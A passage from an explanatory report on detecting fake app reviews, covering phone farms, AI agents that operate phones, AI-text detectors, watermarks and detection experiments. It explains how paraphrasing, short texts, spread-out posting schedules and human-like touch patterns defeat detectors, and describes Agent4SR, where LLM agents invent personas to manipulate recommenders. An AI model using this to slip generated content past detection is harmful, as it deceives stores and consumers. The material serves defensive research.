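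However, many honest people share IP addresses. Offices and universities often send everyone's traffic through one or a few addresses, and mobile networks can put thousands of customers behind a single one. If 5,000 customers share an address and 2% of them review a popular app in a month, 100 accounts will review it from that address. That is more accounts than the academic studies found in most farms. A strict limit per address would therefore affect mobile users most, and app stores have many of them.

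An operator can also appear to be in many places by using a VPN or proxy, which passes traffic through another computer so the store sees that computer's address. Five of the sellers in the interview study used VPNs, and ten said they did not. One used a proxy only when a client wanted installs from a particular country. Another seller blamed deleted reviews on careless VPN use, so changing the address may itself attract attention. Some proxies run through household internet connections, and a store that blocked those addresses would also block the households.

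Organic workers don't need any of this, because they post from their own homes. The team that claimed to organize 15,000 of them would have had thousands of ordinary IP addresses.

Addresses are more useful when they conflict with something else about the account. Rahman and colleagues suggest checking whether the phone model is common in the country the account claims, and whether the mobile operator used to validate the account matches that country. Two sellers in their study posted 159 reviews from a tablet model that the Uruguayan government had given to students. If an account claimed to be in Canada, such a tablet would be a good reason to look further, but not proof, since people move abroad and buy second-hand devices.

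For the studio with thirty loyal reviewers, finding all thirty accounts on one phone at one address would be strong evidence that the developer controlled them. Thirty phones at thirty addresses would be consistent with real fans, but also with a well-equipped review farm.

### Phone farms and the agents that run them

A phone farm is a collection of real phones controlled by one operator. Most of the public information about phone farms from 2025 and 2026 comes from security companies and police, and little of it concerns app reviews. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the company Human Security that AI is making it much easier to start a phone farm for scams. Human Security sells protection against automated fraud, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but AI could plausibly have this effect.

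Farms also need phone numbers, because Google may ask for one to validate an account. One seller in the 2018 interviews said he had used at least 200 numbers for 450 accounts. SIM farms, which keep many SIM cards in use at once, can supply numbers on a larger scale. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes a trial in which the British operator shared intelligence with the National Crime Agency, and which located and disrupted criminal SIM farms. A network operator can see where SIM cards connect, which an app store normally cannot.

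An AI agent can read a phone's screen and decide what to tap, so a farm could use one to open a promoted app, explore it and return a few days later. If a phone has 41 promoted apps and each needs ten minutes of use a day, that takes almost seven hours. Two of the teams in the interview study paid their reviewers only 40 cents a review. A person would not do that much work for that money, but an agent could. The unopened apps and hasty reviews that exposed organic workers in 2020 may therefore become much less reliable evidence. An agent doesn't reduce the number of accounts on a phone, or the number of those accounts that have reviewed the same app. To reduce those numbers, a farm would still have to buy more phones or post fewer reviews.

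Stores might instead try to detect the agents. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and several AI agents touched the screen in 21 apps. The agents swiped in straight lines, while people's swipes curved and wobbled. The agents' taps lasted almost no time because software generated them, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 seconds for a person's tap. The agents also paused to work out their next step, typically for five to ten seconds in one case and 50 to 80 seconds in another.

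Two classifiers that combined 24 measurements of these movements were 98% and 100% accurate in social media apps. Zhu and colleagues then made the agents behave more like people. Rules that relied on a single measurement became much less accurate, and one based on the length of taps fell from 99.8% to about 63%. The better classifier remained accurate, and making only the swipes look more human lowered its accuracy to 94.5%.

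Even that would wrongly flag many people across a whole store. If the error rate were the same for people and agents, and agents made up 1% of users, only about 15% of flagged users would be agents. The experiment also included agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were far behind the best models by the time the paper appeared, and faster models will pause less.

*ActReal* (2026) argues that an agent with system-level access could control both the touches and the motion-sensor readings that an app receives, and so pass checks on either. An operator who altered the operating system to get that access should lose Play Integrity's device verdict, but a manufacturer could ship a certified phone with such an agent already installed. Play Integrity can also warn an app that other software may be controlling the screen. Elliott and Lynch say this warning does not apply to genuine accessibility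 tools, which some disabled people depend on.

These checks would also flag AI agents that people use for honest purposes. Zhu and colleagues describe how the Doubao Mobile Assistant, an AI agent that worked across several apps, triggered WeChat's security systems and led to widespread restrictions on users' accounts.

### Privacy and classifiers that run on the phone

RacketStore's participants agreed, for pay, to let researchers record what was on their screens every five seconds. The same record for every Android user would show who opens dating apps, prayer apps or apps for managing an illness, and few people would accept that to get more accurate star ratings.

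Hernandez and colleagues propose running trained classifiers on the phone, inside an app such as the Play Store. The app would analyze the phone's records and report only suspicious activity to Google. If someone blocked the classifier and then posted suspicious reviews, Google could treat the blocking as a further warning sign.

This would keep the record of app use private, but the report is also sensitive. In the 1% example above, 1,396 of every 100,000 phones would wrongly report an honest owner. Those people would find it hard to challenge the result if the evidence never left the phone and Google kept the model secret. Treating a refusal as suspicious would also pressure anyone who wanted to opt out. A farm would have the classifier on its own phones and could see which behaviour led to penalties.

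Since 2018, Apple has used a device trust score to help identify fraudulent App Store and iTunes transactions. Apple said it used the score only against fraud and had designed it to protect users' privacy (MacRumors, 2018). Google's device recall has similar limits. A developer can read only the three values it stored and may not use them to track people.

Such protections can weaken detection. For privacy reasons, App Attest's keys do not persist after a reinstall, so an honest person who reinstalls an app several times raises the same count that is meant to expose a broker.

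But a store may not need the most intrusive data. The two most useful measurements in RacketStore's app classifier were the number of accounts on the phone that had reviewed the app and the average time between installing and reviewing it. Google handles the accounts, installs and reviews, so it could calculate both without recording what people do inside their apps.

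## Review text: what it revealed before language models and what it reveals now

Reviews are public, unlike phone records, so researchers looked for fakes in the wording early on. The easiest clue was copying. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2008 study that treated duplicate and near-duplicate reviews as fake and trained a detector on them. Plagiarism software could catch such copies, but they were probably not typical of fake reviews. A seller could avoid exact copies by using software that filled in templates or strung together common word sequences, but *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017) notes that readers were likely to recognise the results as fake.

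To get carefully written fakes, Ott and colleagues paid 400 people a dollar each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. They asked each person to imagine working for a hotel's marketing department and write a realistic, positive review in the voice of a guest. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. Three students judged 160 of the reviews and were right between 53% and 62% of the time, and only the best of them did significantly better than guessing. A classifier that counted words, word pairs and psychological categories of words was 89.8% accurate on reviews of hotels that were not in its training data.

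The fake hotel reviews contained more superlatives, used "I" more often and mentioned husbands and vacations more. The genuine reviews had more concrete words, such as "bathroom", "floor" and "small", presumably because the paid writers had seen only a website. These clues are less useful for apps. A paid reviewer can see most of a simple app in a minute. The hotel fakes also averaged 116 words, which left room for telling details that a review saying just "great app" lacks. Anyone using a language model can also ask it for concrete details and fewer superlatives.

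### How well people and chatbots judge reviews

*Combat AI With AI* (2023) found that people could not reliably tell restaurant reviews by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, from real ones. Meng, Harvey and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model and shorter reviews in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025). They first studied 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. These averaged 30 words, a tenth had fewer than four words, and more than half contained a misspelling. They then asked ChatGPT o1 for similar reviews, with varied lengths, a casual tone and an average of five mistakes in every ten reviews.

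They then showed 25 of the resulting reviews and 25 real ones, in random order, to 288 British adults, along with information about each product. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They judged 65.8% of the real reviews to be real, but also 64.2% of the AI-written ones. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and confident people were no more accurate. They were suspicious of praise, so the more stars a review had, the more often they called it fake, whether it was real or AI-written. A fake one-star review of a competitor's product would therefore be more likely to fool them than a fake five-star review.

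Seven chatbots did no better, with accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. On average they caught 9% of the AI-written reviews, and Grok-3 labelled every review real. The AI-written reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36. The chatbots tended to judge longer reviews to be real, which may explain why some did worse than chance.

The paper's subtitle overstates the finding about machines when it describes fake reviews as "indistinguishable to humans and machines". Meng and colleagues asked general-purpose chatbots to judge the reviews and did not test any software built to detect AI text. They also used only 25 AI-written reviews, all from one model.

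People who often use language models may be better at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which most people scored 50% to 52% and training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In those experiments, people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Meng and colleagues found no such advantage among participants who said they were familiar with language models, but their measure of familiarity was cruder, and a 30-word review gives readers much less evidence than a passage of non-fiction.

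### How AI-text detectors work

One kind of detector uses a language model to calculate how predictable a text is. After the words "This app is very", a model might give "good" a probability of 20% and "janky" a probability of 0.05%. People pick unlikely words more often than language models do. A simple detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score called the log-likelihood, and flags texts that score too high. Binoculars, a more elaborate detector, compares the text's predictability under two related models.

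An average of a few numbers is unreliable, so these detectors struggle with short texts. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the length a detector needs:

n = (1/ρ) × ((aσ₀ + bσ₁) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here n is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The average score per token is μ₀ for human text and μ₁ for AI text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the spreads of those scores. The constants a and b depend on the false-positive rate and recall the user wants, and ρ corrects for neighbouring words being related. Suppose the averages differ by 0.25, both spreads are 1 and ρ is 0.54. To catch 80% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones, a is 2.33 and b is 0.84, so the detector needs about 298 tokens. If better models halve the difference between the averages, it needs four times as many.

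Janga and Zhan then tested real detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, along with AI versions from two small open models. The middle columns below show the share of AI texts caught when they set a separate cutoff for each text length, aiming to flag 5% of human texts. The last column shows the results when they set one cutoff on 200-token texts and used it for all lengths.

| Tokens | AI texts caught by Binoculars | AI texts caught by log-likelihood | Human texts flagged by Binoculars with a single cutoff |
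|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 6.8% |

At ten tokens, log-likelihood did no better than flagging texts at random. Fifty tokens is somewhat longer than the average Amazon review that Meng and colleagues studied. If AI had written 100 of 1,000 fifty-token reviews, Binoculars would catch about 22 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 900, so people would have written two thirds of the flagged reviews. The single cutoff would flag 29% of ten-token reviews written by people.

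Other tests also show that length matters, but they differ on which detectors it affects. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that Fast-DetectGPT, another probability-based detector, caught 72% of AI texts at full length but 32% at 50 words. A detector called RADAR appeared to do better on short texts only because it also flagged 61% of the human ones. Binoculars was stable at every length, contrary to Janga and Zhan's results. The two studies used different texts, and a store would have to test any detector on its own reviews before trusting it.

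**Trained classifiers.** A second approach trains a classifier to learn the differences between human and AI text from labelled examples. These classifiers can work on much shorter texts. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.874 on passages of 25 characters, 0.969 at 100 characters and 1.000 at 400. However, the researchers trained a separate version for each length and tested it on the same kind of academic writing it was trained on. On social media posts, *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that the best classifier's AUC was about 7.5% higher for posts of more than 150 characters than for posts of 50. Classifiers also have trouble with very short texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the AI texts that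 the detector missed were most often 14 words long, while the human texts that it wrongly flagged were most often 34 words long.

The most relevant test for app stores is in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, by Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026). They had six language models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini and DeepSeek, write nearly 79,000 reviews of local businesses, based on summaries of real Google reviews from before 2018. A RoBERTa classifier trained on these reviews had an F1 of 0.9998 on further reviews from the same collection. It also did well on reviews from three models that were not used in its training, including Grok 4. On health-app reviews of 20 to 100 words, its F1 was 0.996.

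This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that nobody can tell AI reviews from real ones, because the classifier had an easier task than the people did. The AI reviews in its training and test sets came from the same 50 prompts, whereas a seller would use its own. Those AI reviews also had far more punctuation and a more varied vocabulary than the human reviews. When Schäfer and colleagues tried the classifier on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from another collection, its F1 fell to between 0.30 and 0.41. They also tested no reviews under 20 words, and many app-store reviews are shorter than that.

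**Watermarks.** The company that runs a language model can also hide a pattern in its output. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each word, and the model favours green words. Human text should be about half green. If watermarked text is 70% green, a 200-word review would have about 140 green words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-word review would have about 14, and about 6% of human reviews of that length would have at least that many. Meng and colleagues conclude that current watermarks do not work on texts as short as reviews. A watermark also helps only if the seller uses a model that has one, and a seller can avoid it by running an open model without a watermark on its own computers.

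### What paraphrasing changes

*Attacking Only Half the Data* paraphrased each text by replacing about a fifth of its words with synonyms. This worked best against probability-based detectors, one of the two main kinds, because it swapped likely words for less likely ones. It had barely any effect on the other kind, trained classifiers.

A classifier can still fail on paraphrased text unlike the text it was trained on. Schäfer and colleagues took a classifier trained on film reviews and tested it on their Google reviews. Their scores imply that it caught about 95% of the unaltered AI reviews but only 53% of those altered with word replacements, typos and similar changes. It also wrongly flagged more than half of the human reviews. The classifier they trained on their own collection caught essentially all the altered reviews, but its training data included thousands of reviews altered in the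 same ways.

These shares have to be worked out from the paper's F1 scores, which average the results for human and AI text even when a test contains only one of them. In such a test, a perfect result scores 1.0, but a single mistake lowers the score to about 0.5. Schäfer and colleagues misread some of these scores as meaning that their classifier missed half of the texts, which its overall F1 of 0.9998 rules out.

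### How many reviews AI writes

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of AI-written reviews on Apple's App Store or Google Play. Most estimates cover other sites and come from companies that sell AI detection.

One of the exceptions came from university researchers. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran a commercial detector, ZeroGPT, on reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, used a detector sold by his own company, Pangram. The Transparency Company, which makes software for finding fake reviews, gave its estimate in a report covered by ABC News in *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Originality.ai, which also sells AI detection, published a figure for Amazon in its *AI Studies*. The highest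 estimate comes from a detection company's press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted as *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024).

| Estimate | Reviews examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 124,513 Amazon camera and video reviews | Flagged share rose from about 3% to 6% by 2023 |
| Knight and colleagues | 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants | Flagged share rose from about 1.5% to 2.3% by 2023 |
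| Spero | 30,000 prominent reviews of 500 Amazon bestsellers | 3% AI-written |
| Transparency Company, in ABC News | 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services | 2.3 million (3.2%) partly or wholly AI-written |
| *AI Studies* | 26,000 Amazon reviews | Up about 400% since ChatGPT's release |
| Journal of Cyber Policy | Holiday shopping reviews | 31.5% "likely" AI-written |

Knight and colleagues' figures are the most informative because they can be used to estimate the detector's false positive rate. Almost nobody used AI to write reviews before ChatGPT, so the 3% of Amazon reviews that ZeroGPT flagged from that period must have been mostly false positives. If that error rate stayed the same, AI wrote about 3% of the Amazon reviews by 2023 and less than 1% of the Yelp reviews. ZeroGPT could not score 23.3% of the Yelp reviews because they were too short.

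Several estimates are close to 3%, but they cover different kinds of reviews, and none is more recent than mid-2025. The 31.5% figure is about ten times higher, and it is for reviews that are "likely AI-generated". The headline used "likely fake" instead, which is a different claim. The 400% rise can't be used to work out how common AI reviews are, since it could be a rise from 1% to 5% or from 0.1% to 0.5%.

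The only figures for app stores come from DoubleVerify, a company that sells protection against advertising fraud. *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (DoubleVerify, 2025) reports that the company found more than three times as many apps with AI-written fake reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that, according to DoubleVerify's researchers, they had found tens of thousands of such reviews on thousands of malicious apps. That is tiny compared with the more than one billion ratings and reviews that Apple alone handles in a year. But DoubleVerify was looking for apps that defraud advertisers, so its count is weak evidence about other apps.

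*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) analyzed ratings and review volume instead of text, which avoided the weaknesses of text detectors. The study used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews to measure changes in the seven days after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices in 2023 and 2024. It compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. After these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ones. New models also set off short bursts of reviews.

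Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may have removed more of the fake praise, and that their method cannot show what share of reviews AI wrote. The effects came mainly from new models, not price cuts, which makes sense because generating the text already cost almost nothing. At GPT-4o mini's July 2024 price, a dollar bought enough output for about 40,000 reviews of 40 tokens each.

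### Why a perfect detector would still flag honest people

Even a perfect AI-text detector would flag genuine reviews that a chatbot had polished. ABC News reported that some non-native English speakers use AI to get the language right. Amazon and Trustpilot allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience, while Yelp requires people to write their own. Spero found that 93% of the AI-written reviews in his Amazon sample carried a "Verified Purchase" badge. He takes this to mean that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust, but it could also mean that many of the writers were real customers, and he accepts that some probably were.

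Suppose a million honest people post reviews and 5% of them use a chatbot to polish the wording, while review farms post 10,000 AI-written fakes. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 60,000 reviews, and 50,000 of them would be honest.

Existing detectors have particular trouble with human writing that AI has polished. Most of the evidence comes from peer reviews of scientific papers, which are much longer than app reviews. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught 98.3% and 95.8% of fully AI-written reviews, but every detector it tested struggled with polished human reviews. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a detector called MELD flagged 39.5% of polished human reviews and 0.1% of unpolished ones. A store that banned AI-written reviews but allowed polishing would therefore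 punish many people who had followed its rules.

Labelling the reviews instead of deleting them would still do some harm. In an experiment by Knight and colleagues, people rated the same product reviews as less useful and persuasive when told AI had written them. The difference disappeared when the researchers said the reviews were based on verified experiences, which suggests readers mainly worry about whether the customer is real.

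### Whether a set of reviews has one source

A store can also ask whether the same person or group produced a set of reviews, which is a separate question from whether AI wrote them. Five hundred customers may each ask ChatGPT to help write a review, and one seller may write fifty reviews by hand.

A set contains far more text than a single review, which helps with both questions. Janga and Zhan's measurements imply that averaging the log-likelihood scores of about 600 ten-token texts, or six 200-token texts, could catch 80% of AI-written sets with a 5% false-positive rate. This assumes that AI wrote all of the texts in a set or none of them. An app's reviews are usually a mixture, so a store would need another signal, such as a group of accounts with many apps in common, to choose which reviews to combine. Even then, a high score would show only that AI wrote the set.

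Repeated wording is better evidence of a common source. Gilit Saporta of DoubleVerify told Lazzaro that her team could spot some AI-written app reviews only by analysing them on a massive scale, which revealed recurring phrases. DoubleVerify judged half of the reviews of one streaming app to be fake, partly because supposedly different people used the same syntax and capitalised the first letter of every word. They also gave five stars alongside criticism such as "not quite there yet". DoubleVerify does not report how often these signs appear in honest reviews, so its 50% figure is hard to assess. Capitalising every word is still more informative than a stock phrase like "great app", because far fewer honest people do it.

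Shared talking points are harder to interpret. *Sem-Detect* (2026) found that different AI models tend to make similar points about the same scientific paper, while human reviewers raise more varied and unusual ones. By comparing points as well as wording, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3.5% of human reviews that AI had polished. A store could similarly check whether a group of reviews praises the same three features while other users mention dozens. But if different models make similar points without coordination, so will unrelated customers who ask chatbots to write their reviews. Too little variety may therefore show that AI chose what to say, but not that one seller was behind the reviews. A seller can also add variety easily. Schäfer and colleagues used 117 tones and 50 prompts, and their AI reviews had, on average, a richer vocabulary than the human ones.

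Factual mistakes might be more revealing. Suppose an update removes an app's dark mode in September, and in November twenty new accounts praise that feature. The store knows which version it delivered to each phone, so it can check whether those reviewers could have seen dark mode. A 2025 study of Amazon reviews, cited by Schäfer and colleagues, gives some reason to expect such mistakes. It found that AI-written reviews usually echoed the product description instead of describing real use. Nobody seems to have measured how often such mistakes appear in app-store reviews. Honest reviewers may also make them, because they remember an older version or use a chatbot with outdated information about the app. A seller of fake reviews could avoid them by giving the model the current release notes, which would cost almost nothing, or by having an AI agent use the app before it writes.

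## Experiments with detectors on reviews written by language models

A store can combine a review's text with evidence about timing, accounts and devices. To test this approach on AI-written campaigns, researchers have language models write fake reviews, add them to real data and run a detector on the mixture. They then know which reviews are fake, but they also have to decide which accounts post them and when, and a detector may just learn to recognise the patterns those decisions create.

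If an experimenter dates all the fake reviews of an app that gets few reviews within the same two days, any burst detector will find them, however well the model writes. This doesn't show that the detector would catch a seller who posts slowly. An artificial schedule can also give fakes away less obviously, for instance by spreading them evenly over day and night, even though real customers sleep at night. The like-farm experiment avoided this problem because real sellers chose when to deliver. Readers of a study with injected fakes need to check how the experimenter chose the dates, whether the detector could use them, and whether it still worked on a different schedule.

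### FraudSquad

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*, had three open language models each write about 2,500 positive reviews, five for each of 500 Amazon products. They gave the models the product's description and its first genuine review, and asked for varied reviews of up to 100 words. The reviews shared little wording, so a search for near-copies would have missed most of them. GPT-4.1 rated them more convincing than human-written five-star reviews, but this is weak evidence of quality because Meng and colleagues found that chatbots could not tell real reviews from AI-written ones.

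The researchers assigned the fake reviews to existing accounts, two per account, as if someone had hijacked those accounts. They were more likely to choose accounts that had already written more reviews. They set each posting time at random within five days of the product's first genuine review.

These accounts would be hard to catch with a co-review graph, because each had a genuine history and only two fake reviews. The products would be easier to catch, because they had low ratings and few reviews, so five five-star reviews in their first five days would stand out. The paper describes each account as posting both reviews "for a target product". If that means the same product, a simple check for repeat reviewers would expose many of the fakes, and Google Play would not allow the second review.

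The detector, FraudSquad, uses the small language model BERT to turn each review's text into a list of numbers. It links reviews by the same account, and reviews of the same product that have the same star rating or are from the same month. A graph neural network then scores each review from its text and these links. Liu and colleagues trained it on 1% of the Amazon reviews (about 890, of which roughly 25 would have been fake), used another 9% for validation, and tested it on the rest.

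They also tested FraudSquad on two sets of human-written fakes. One came from Yelp and was labeled by Yelp's own filter. The other came from a Chinese question-and-answer site where paid crowds had planted promotional questions and answers. In every test, FraudSquad flagged a fixed share of the data.

| Fakes | Share of data that is fake | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
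| Written by Llama 3 | 2.8% | 3% | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| Written by Qwen2 | 2.8% | 3% | 92.4% | 99.0% |
| Written by a small DeepSeek-R1 model | 2.8% | 3% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Yelp, human-written | 13.3% | 15% | 33.7% | 38.0% |
| Chinese site, human-written | 34.2% | 30% | 99.9% | 87.7% |

FraudSquad did almost as well as possible on the AI-written reviews. It flagged slightly more reviews than there were fakes, so its precision could not have exceeded about 93%. It wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 0.4% of genuine reviews. Four earlier graph-based fraud detectors had precision between 22% and 78% on the same data.

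The detector probably relied mostly on the text of the reviews. All the fakes in each test came from one model and one prompt, and the genuine reviews dated from 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. Recognising AI writing was therefore nearly the same task as recognising a fake. This would not be true on a store where honest customers polish their reviews with chatbots. Liu and colleagues report that a simple classifier using only the text was reasonably accurate, and that the links between reviews helped most on the human-written fakes. They trained and tested on each model's reviews separately, so the results don't show whether a detector trained on Llama's reviews would catch Qwen's.

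Liu and colleagues tested only one posting schedule, so the experiment also cannot show how much FraudSquad relied on the five-day window. The detector uses only the month of each review, so it could not detect an hour-long burst. But the window put most of a product's fakes in the same month, which linked them to one another. A seller who spread them over a year would break many of those links, though not the links between reviews with the same number of stars.

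### Accounts run by an AI agent

FraudSquad's fake reviews used genuine accounts, but in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents build accounts from scratch. A shilling attack adds fake users to a system that recommends products based on people's ratings, to make it recommend a particular product more or less often.

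Their attack, Agent4SR, first prompts GPT-4o-mini to invent a person who would like the target product, including their age, occupation, interests and reviewing habits. The agent then browses other products, chooses some that suit this person, and rates and reviews them. It keeps a record of its earlier choices, which helps keep the account's tastes consistent. Its reviews of other products mention features they share with the target, so a recommender that uses review text may associate the two. It also gives the target the highest rating or a positive review.

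Gu and colleagues tested the attack on three Amazon data sets, covering books, car products and pet supplies, each with 880 to 3,441 real users. They added one fake user for every 20 real ones. Two existing detectors, published in 2015 and 2018, did worse on these fake accounts than on those from any older attack in the comparison.

Both detectors looked mainly at ratings. Gu and colleagues excluded the detection of AI-written text from their study, and they don't describe any posting times. They show that an agent can choose and rate products in a way that defeats these two old detectors, but not that it could evade detection based on timing, devices or a modern text classifier. Each set of accounts in their procedure also promotes only one product, so a detector would find no accounts reused across clients.

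*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a graph neural network meant to catch these agents. It links users, reviews and products, and accounts for when each action happened. It also uses the review text, the product descriptions and the gaps between each user's reviews. The paper reports results for five attacks, including Agent4SR, on film ratings from MovieLens, Amazon books, Amazon clothing and Yelp. The number of fake users ranged from 0.5% to 5% of the number of real ones.

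TH-GNN reportedly had an average F1 of 0.825 against Agent4SR, compared with 0.716 for a text-only detector. Its F1 averaged 0.872 over all five attacks when 1% of users were fake. Removing timing lowered this to 0.821, while removing text lowered it to 0.839. However, Swarup and colleagues say that text mattered most against Agent4SR alone.

These results would be directly relevant to AI-written campaigns if they were reliable, but the reported false-alarm rates give reason to doubt them. The paper lists the same rates, shown below, for all four datasets, although MovieLens had 6,040 users and Amazon books had 294,000.

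| Attack | TH-GNN | Statistical detector | Text-only detector | Graph-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 3.2% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Random ratings plus popular items | 3.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| AUSH, which imitates real ratings | 3.8% | 10.5% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| GraphAttack, which targets graph-based recommenders | 4.1% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Agent4SR | 4.4% | 12.5% | 9.6% | 11.0% |

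Measurements on such different data should vary at least a little between datasets. The rates also rise by exactly the same amount from each attack to the next, in every column. The paper explains neither pattern.

The F1 scores don't fit the false-alarm rates either. In the ablation test, about 1% of users were fake, or 100 for every 10,000 genuine users. The full system reportedly caught 89.6% of fake users and flagged 4.1% of genuine ones, which would mean about 90 correct flags and 410 wrong ones. Precision would then be 18% and F1 about 0.30, far below the reported 0.872. An F1 of 0.872 would require about a fifth of the test users to be fake, and the paper doesn't mention such a test set.

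The text results have similar problems. Swarup and colleagues say the text-only detector does no better than chance without review text, yet they report F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.80 for it on MovieLens, which contains no review text. TH-GNN reportedly scored 0.821 against Agent4SR on MovieLens, almost the same as its 0.826 average on the three datasets with text. These scores are hard to reconcile with text being the most important signal for this attack.

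*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out users with suspicious rating histories. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the products each one rated and judges whether a genuine person would choose them. It doesn't read the users' reviews, so the system isn't the text-only detector it is supposed to be. Li and colleagues report that the system caught every fake user on MovieLens and flagged at most 0.10% of genuine ones. Their fake users came from older kinds of attack with no AI-written reviews, so this result doesn't fill the gap either.

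Swarup and colleagues also don't explain how they assigned posting times to the fake accounts. They describe the older attacks as having a "flat injection timeline" that is already distinctive, so timing may have mattered in their test because of how they created the fakes. The original Agent4SR paper could not have supplied a schedule, and their reference to it gives the wrong authors and title. Other researchers could check the results using the published code, but until someone does, the TH-GNN results are very weak evidence about which signals catch AI agents.

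### What happens when the schedule changes

The clearest test of timing comes from Telegram, where channels broadcast posts to their subscribers. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added campaigns written by a language model to real posts from up to 195 channels about conflicts in the Middle East. Each campaign had five, ten or 20 invented channels. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four promoting a fictional story.

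The researchers varied the campaigns in 20 ways and generated each version three times. The channels copied a text, reworded it, translated it or retold it in their own style. They posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Each detector scored channels on how often they matched other channels. Most detectors stopped working well when the campaign changed the feature they measured.

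| What the detector looks for | Favourable case, AUC | Harder case, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts, 1.00 | Reworded posts, 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Posts in the same two-minute slots | Within five minutes, 0.95 to 0.97 | Spread over six hours, 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day, 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day, 0.87 to 0.94 |

Spreading the posts over six hours made the timing detector no better than guessing. This illustrates the injected-timing problem, since a study that used only the five-minute schedule would have reported that timing works very well on AI-written campaigns. The result doesn't rule out every timing method, because six hours is long compared with two-minute slots but short compared with the week-long window in the CopyCatch example.

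The detector that compared meaning worked regardless of timing, rewording or language, as long as the channels posted often. It did much worse on quiet campaigns than its AUC suggests. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching eight of ten campaign channels meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the genuine ones, or roughly 32 channels. These errors affected 30% of the channels in one political group but none of the eight Israeli channels, because outlets that repeat the same sources resemble a campaign.

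App reviews would probably be harder for this detector. Even the quiet campaigns published 14 posts per channel in two weeks, but an account normally reviews an app only once, so the method would again depend on campaigns reusing accounts. Honest reviews of the same app also tend to discuss the same features.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then put the campaigns into a simulation where a language model wrote all the channels' posts. By the detector's measure, the genuine channels' posts became about 40 times as similar to each other, and the detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, partly because the campaign channels posted more cover material. The simulation also exaggerates the problem, because one model wrote everything in response to the same news, while real customers use various chatbots and have their own experiences. Still, a campaign's similar wording will plausibly stand out less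 as honest people rely more on AI to write for them.

### Attackers who adapt

No attacker in these experiments saw which accounts the detector caught and then changed tactics. Liu and colleagues used one fixed campaign. Gu and colleagues designed agents to look genuine but did not adjust them in response to a detector. Swarup and colleagues left attacks on their timing signal to future work. Antonakaki and Ioannidis came closest because they tested evasive campaigns as well as obvious ones, but they fixed every version in advance.

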